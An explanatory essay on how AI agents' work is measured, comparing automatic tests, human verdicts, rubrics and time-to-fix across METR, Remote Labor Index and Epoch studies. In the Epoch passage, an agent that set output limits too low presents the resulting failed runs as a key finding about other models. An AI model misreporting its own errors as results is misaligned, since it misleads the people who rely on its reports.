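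- A human verdict records whether a client or colleague would accept the work as it stands.
- A rubric splits the job into yes-or-no criteria and reports the share that the work meets.
- A measure of partial progress estimates how close the work is to being acceptable, for example by how long a person would need to finish it.

### One function, four marks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) has examples of software marked in all four ways. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real requests from two large open-source projects to an agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

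One request was for a function that cuts a section out of a piece of text. Computers store some emoji, such as a family of four, as several characters, and the function had to treat each emoji as one character. The project's developers had written 26 tests for the function, and the agent could not see them.

| Way of marking | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Passed |
| Human verdict | Not acceptable as it stands |
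| Rubric | 1 of 5 criteria met |
| Partial progress | About 15 minutes from acceptable |

The agent's function worked, but it lacked adequate tests and documentation, broke the project's formatting rules, and was longer than necessary. Someone could have used it immediately in a weekend project, but a maintainer, someone who helps decide what goes into a shared project, would have sent it back.

The four methods can also rank work in different orders. Another of the agent's submissions failed its tests because it ignored settings that users had registered, but it met two of the five criteria, while the function that worked met only one. A third submission did its main job and also met two criteria, but it needed 30 minutes of repairs, twice as long as the first. Counting the criteria equally was therefore a poor way to estimate how much work remained, though the repair times are themselves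 rough guesses by METR's reviewers.

### Do maintainers accept code that passes its tests?

Across the 18 requests, the agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge into the project without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16.

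METR (2026) followed this with a larger study that used real maintainers and problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that people have checked for fairness. Four maintainers from three of the projects in the set reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the problems, without being told who or what had written each one. The changes came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

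METR counted that 68% as 100%, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

The adjustment is based on only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error do not include the uncertainty this adds. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points. Even a 16-point gap would mean that test results overstate how often changes are accepted.

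The comparison put the agents at one disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. All five models are also more than a year old.

Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the 27 problems involved, so on this benchmark the tests' errors mostly favoured the models.

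The marking method also greatly affects another popular measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when automatic tests marked its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did.

The maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than those of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their reasons showed progress that the verdicts alone did not. Many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, while the older model had more often failed the tests.

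Maintainers' decisions are harder to interpret outside an experiment. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) question whether researchers can infer anything about an agent's ability from these decisions without also examining the review discussion. For example, a maintainer might reject a sound repair because someone else had already fixed the fault.

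### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no human judgments to score a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects, mostly samples of past work supplied by freelancers, cover fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

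| Date | Best result | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November figure from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Better tools account for part of the rise. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work before submission.

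The automation rate gives a $20 job the same weight as a $10,000 one. Mazeika and colleagues report the dollar figures separately. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Claude's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money, so it had succeeded mainly on cheaper work.

Even an automation rate of 100% would not mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but consider its tasks too self-contained to show that a whole profession could be automated.

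### Does partial credit flatter unusable work?

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but gave them up. A design could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, because nobody had managed to write down everything that makes a design good.

The research organisation Epoch AI has kept its rubrics, and its results show that work can meet most of the criteria and still be unacceptable. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its employees' jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

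In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report with that mistake could satisfy most of a rubric and still mislead anyone who relied on it. In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

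A model can score 65% on a rubric and still produce almost no acceptable work. If a job had ten essential criteria and the model met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time.

The best argument for a binary mark on long tasks is that it matches the decision made about the work. A client accepts a floor plan or sends it back, and a maintainer merges a change or does not. The argument is weaker for short factual questions, where a mark of right or wrong often matches no decision anyone has to make.

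However, work that fails the human verdict can still save time if someone finishes it. METR estimated that the four submissions that passed their tests, all of which failed that verdict, would take an average of 26 minutes to repair. The original developers had spent an average of 78 minutes on each request. If reading the agent's work took another ten minutes, a developer would spend 36 minutes instead of 78. The real saving may be smaller or even negative, since experienced developers in an earlier METR trial worked more slowly when they used AI.

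The time a person needs to check and finish the work is therefore a more useful measure of partial progress than the share of criteria met, though it takes more effort to collect. A designer who prefers a rubric can mark some criteria as essential, fail any work that misses one of them, and report the other criteria as partial credit.

### How often do graders agree?

Yes-or-no verdicts look very reliable on the Remote Labor Index, where graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a piece of work. They agreed only 56.9% of the time when asked which of two agents had come closer to completing a project, or whether the two had tied.

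The first figure is much less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the work was bad. Two graders who each accepted 3% of the work at random would still agree 94% of the time. For the second figure, random choices would give 33% agreement, and graders gave directly opposite answers only 5.9% of the time. So these results do not show that people judge more consistently when they have to answer yes or no. Measuring agreement again on the newest agents would be far more informative, because at an automation rate of 41%, random verdicts would agree only about 52% of the time.

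METR's maintainers provide a harder test, because all 47 human-written changes they reviewed had already been merged. They rejected 32% of them, but rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was over borderline changes. On a pass-or-fail test, a slightly stricter reviewer will give such a change the opposite verdict, while on a graded scale the two reviewers' marks would be close. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

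Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The center tuned the judge on four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
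| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but it accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work. One likely reason is that a judge needs the same skills as the agents it grades. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge that cannot operate 3D software will miss this. The judge was also tuned on a set with very few acceptable pieces of work. A judge like this can help a developer compare two versions of an agent, but its acceptance rate should not be reported as an automation rate.

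### What does one average hide?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A manager deciding what to delegate needs the separate figures. The average can also change with the mix of tasks, even if the agents stay the same. A laboratory that delegated equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks would report a success rate of 52%, and one that delegated four monitoring tasks for every coding task would report 68%.

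The time a task takes a person does not always predict whether an AI agent can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not do some jobs that professionals finish quickly, such as transcribing music.

### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will complete ten independent runs without a failure only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Another agent could also average 90% by always succeeding on nine tenths of the tasks and always failing on the rest.

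| What the user needs | 90% chance on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One success in one run | 90% | 90% |
| Ten successes in ten runs of one task | 35% | 90% |
| Success on ten different tasks | 35% | 35% |
| At least one success in two runs of one task | 99% | 90% |

A company that wants an agent to process the same kind of invoice every night would much prefer the second agent, once the company had checked that the agent could do that task. Someone who wants a logo and can reject a bad one would prefer the first, because a second attempt will usually succeed. Retrying helps only if someone recognises the failure, so it does not help when an agent changes a customer's booking wrongly and nobody notices.

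Real agents fall between these two extremes. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tested agents on simulated customer service tasks and repeated each task. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 60% of single runs, but it succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than 25% of the tasks. If it had a 60% chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been below 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-4o is now old, but the method is easy to repeat. A tester can run each task several times and publish the share of tasks that succeed every time, the share that succeed at least once, and the average success rate.

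### Does all-or-nothing marking make progress look sudden?

As language models grew, their scores on some tasks stayed near zero and then shot up, as if the models had suddenly acquired an ability. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring method often caused this pattern. GPT-3 models' accuracy on arithmetic seemed to jump with size when only entirely correct answers counted, but it improved steadily when the researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct string of digits.

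The same effect could make progress on long tasks look faster than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that every project in the Remote Labor Index had ten requirements and that an agent met each one independently of the others. The last column gives the success rate per requirement that would produce each automation rate.

| Date | Automation rate | Success rate per requirement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 69% |
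| July 2026 | 15.8% | 83% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 92% |

Between July and November, the automation rate rose more than four times as fast per month as it had before July, while the success rate per requirement rose only about a third faster. Real projects are less tidy, but anyone who extrapolates the automation rate is making some assumption about the underlying success rates.

A binary mark also hides differences between agents when nearly all of them fail. In October 2025, the six agents on the index had completed between two and six projects each, too few to rank them confidently. Mazeika and colleagues also asked graders which of two agents had come closer to completing a project, and turned the answers into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Manus had a rating of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so graders would favour Manus about 64% of the time. Newer models generally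 had higher ratings, a sign of steady improvement before the automation rate had moved much.

Later work suggests that pass-or-fail scoring does not explain every sudden jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text during pretraining. On some tests, models performed no better than chance until their text prediction reached a certain quality, then began to improve. The same turning point appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with graded measures, including the Brier score. Graded scores can reveal improvement that binary scores hide, but they cannot guarantee a warning before a model gains a new ability.

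Even when graded scores rise smoothly, the jump in completed work can matter to the people who use it. A client gains little when a floor plan goes from three wrong measurements to one, but a great deal when the last one is corrected.
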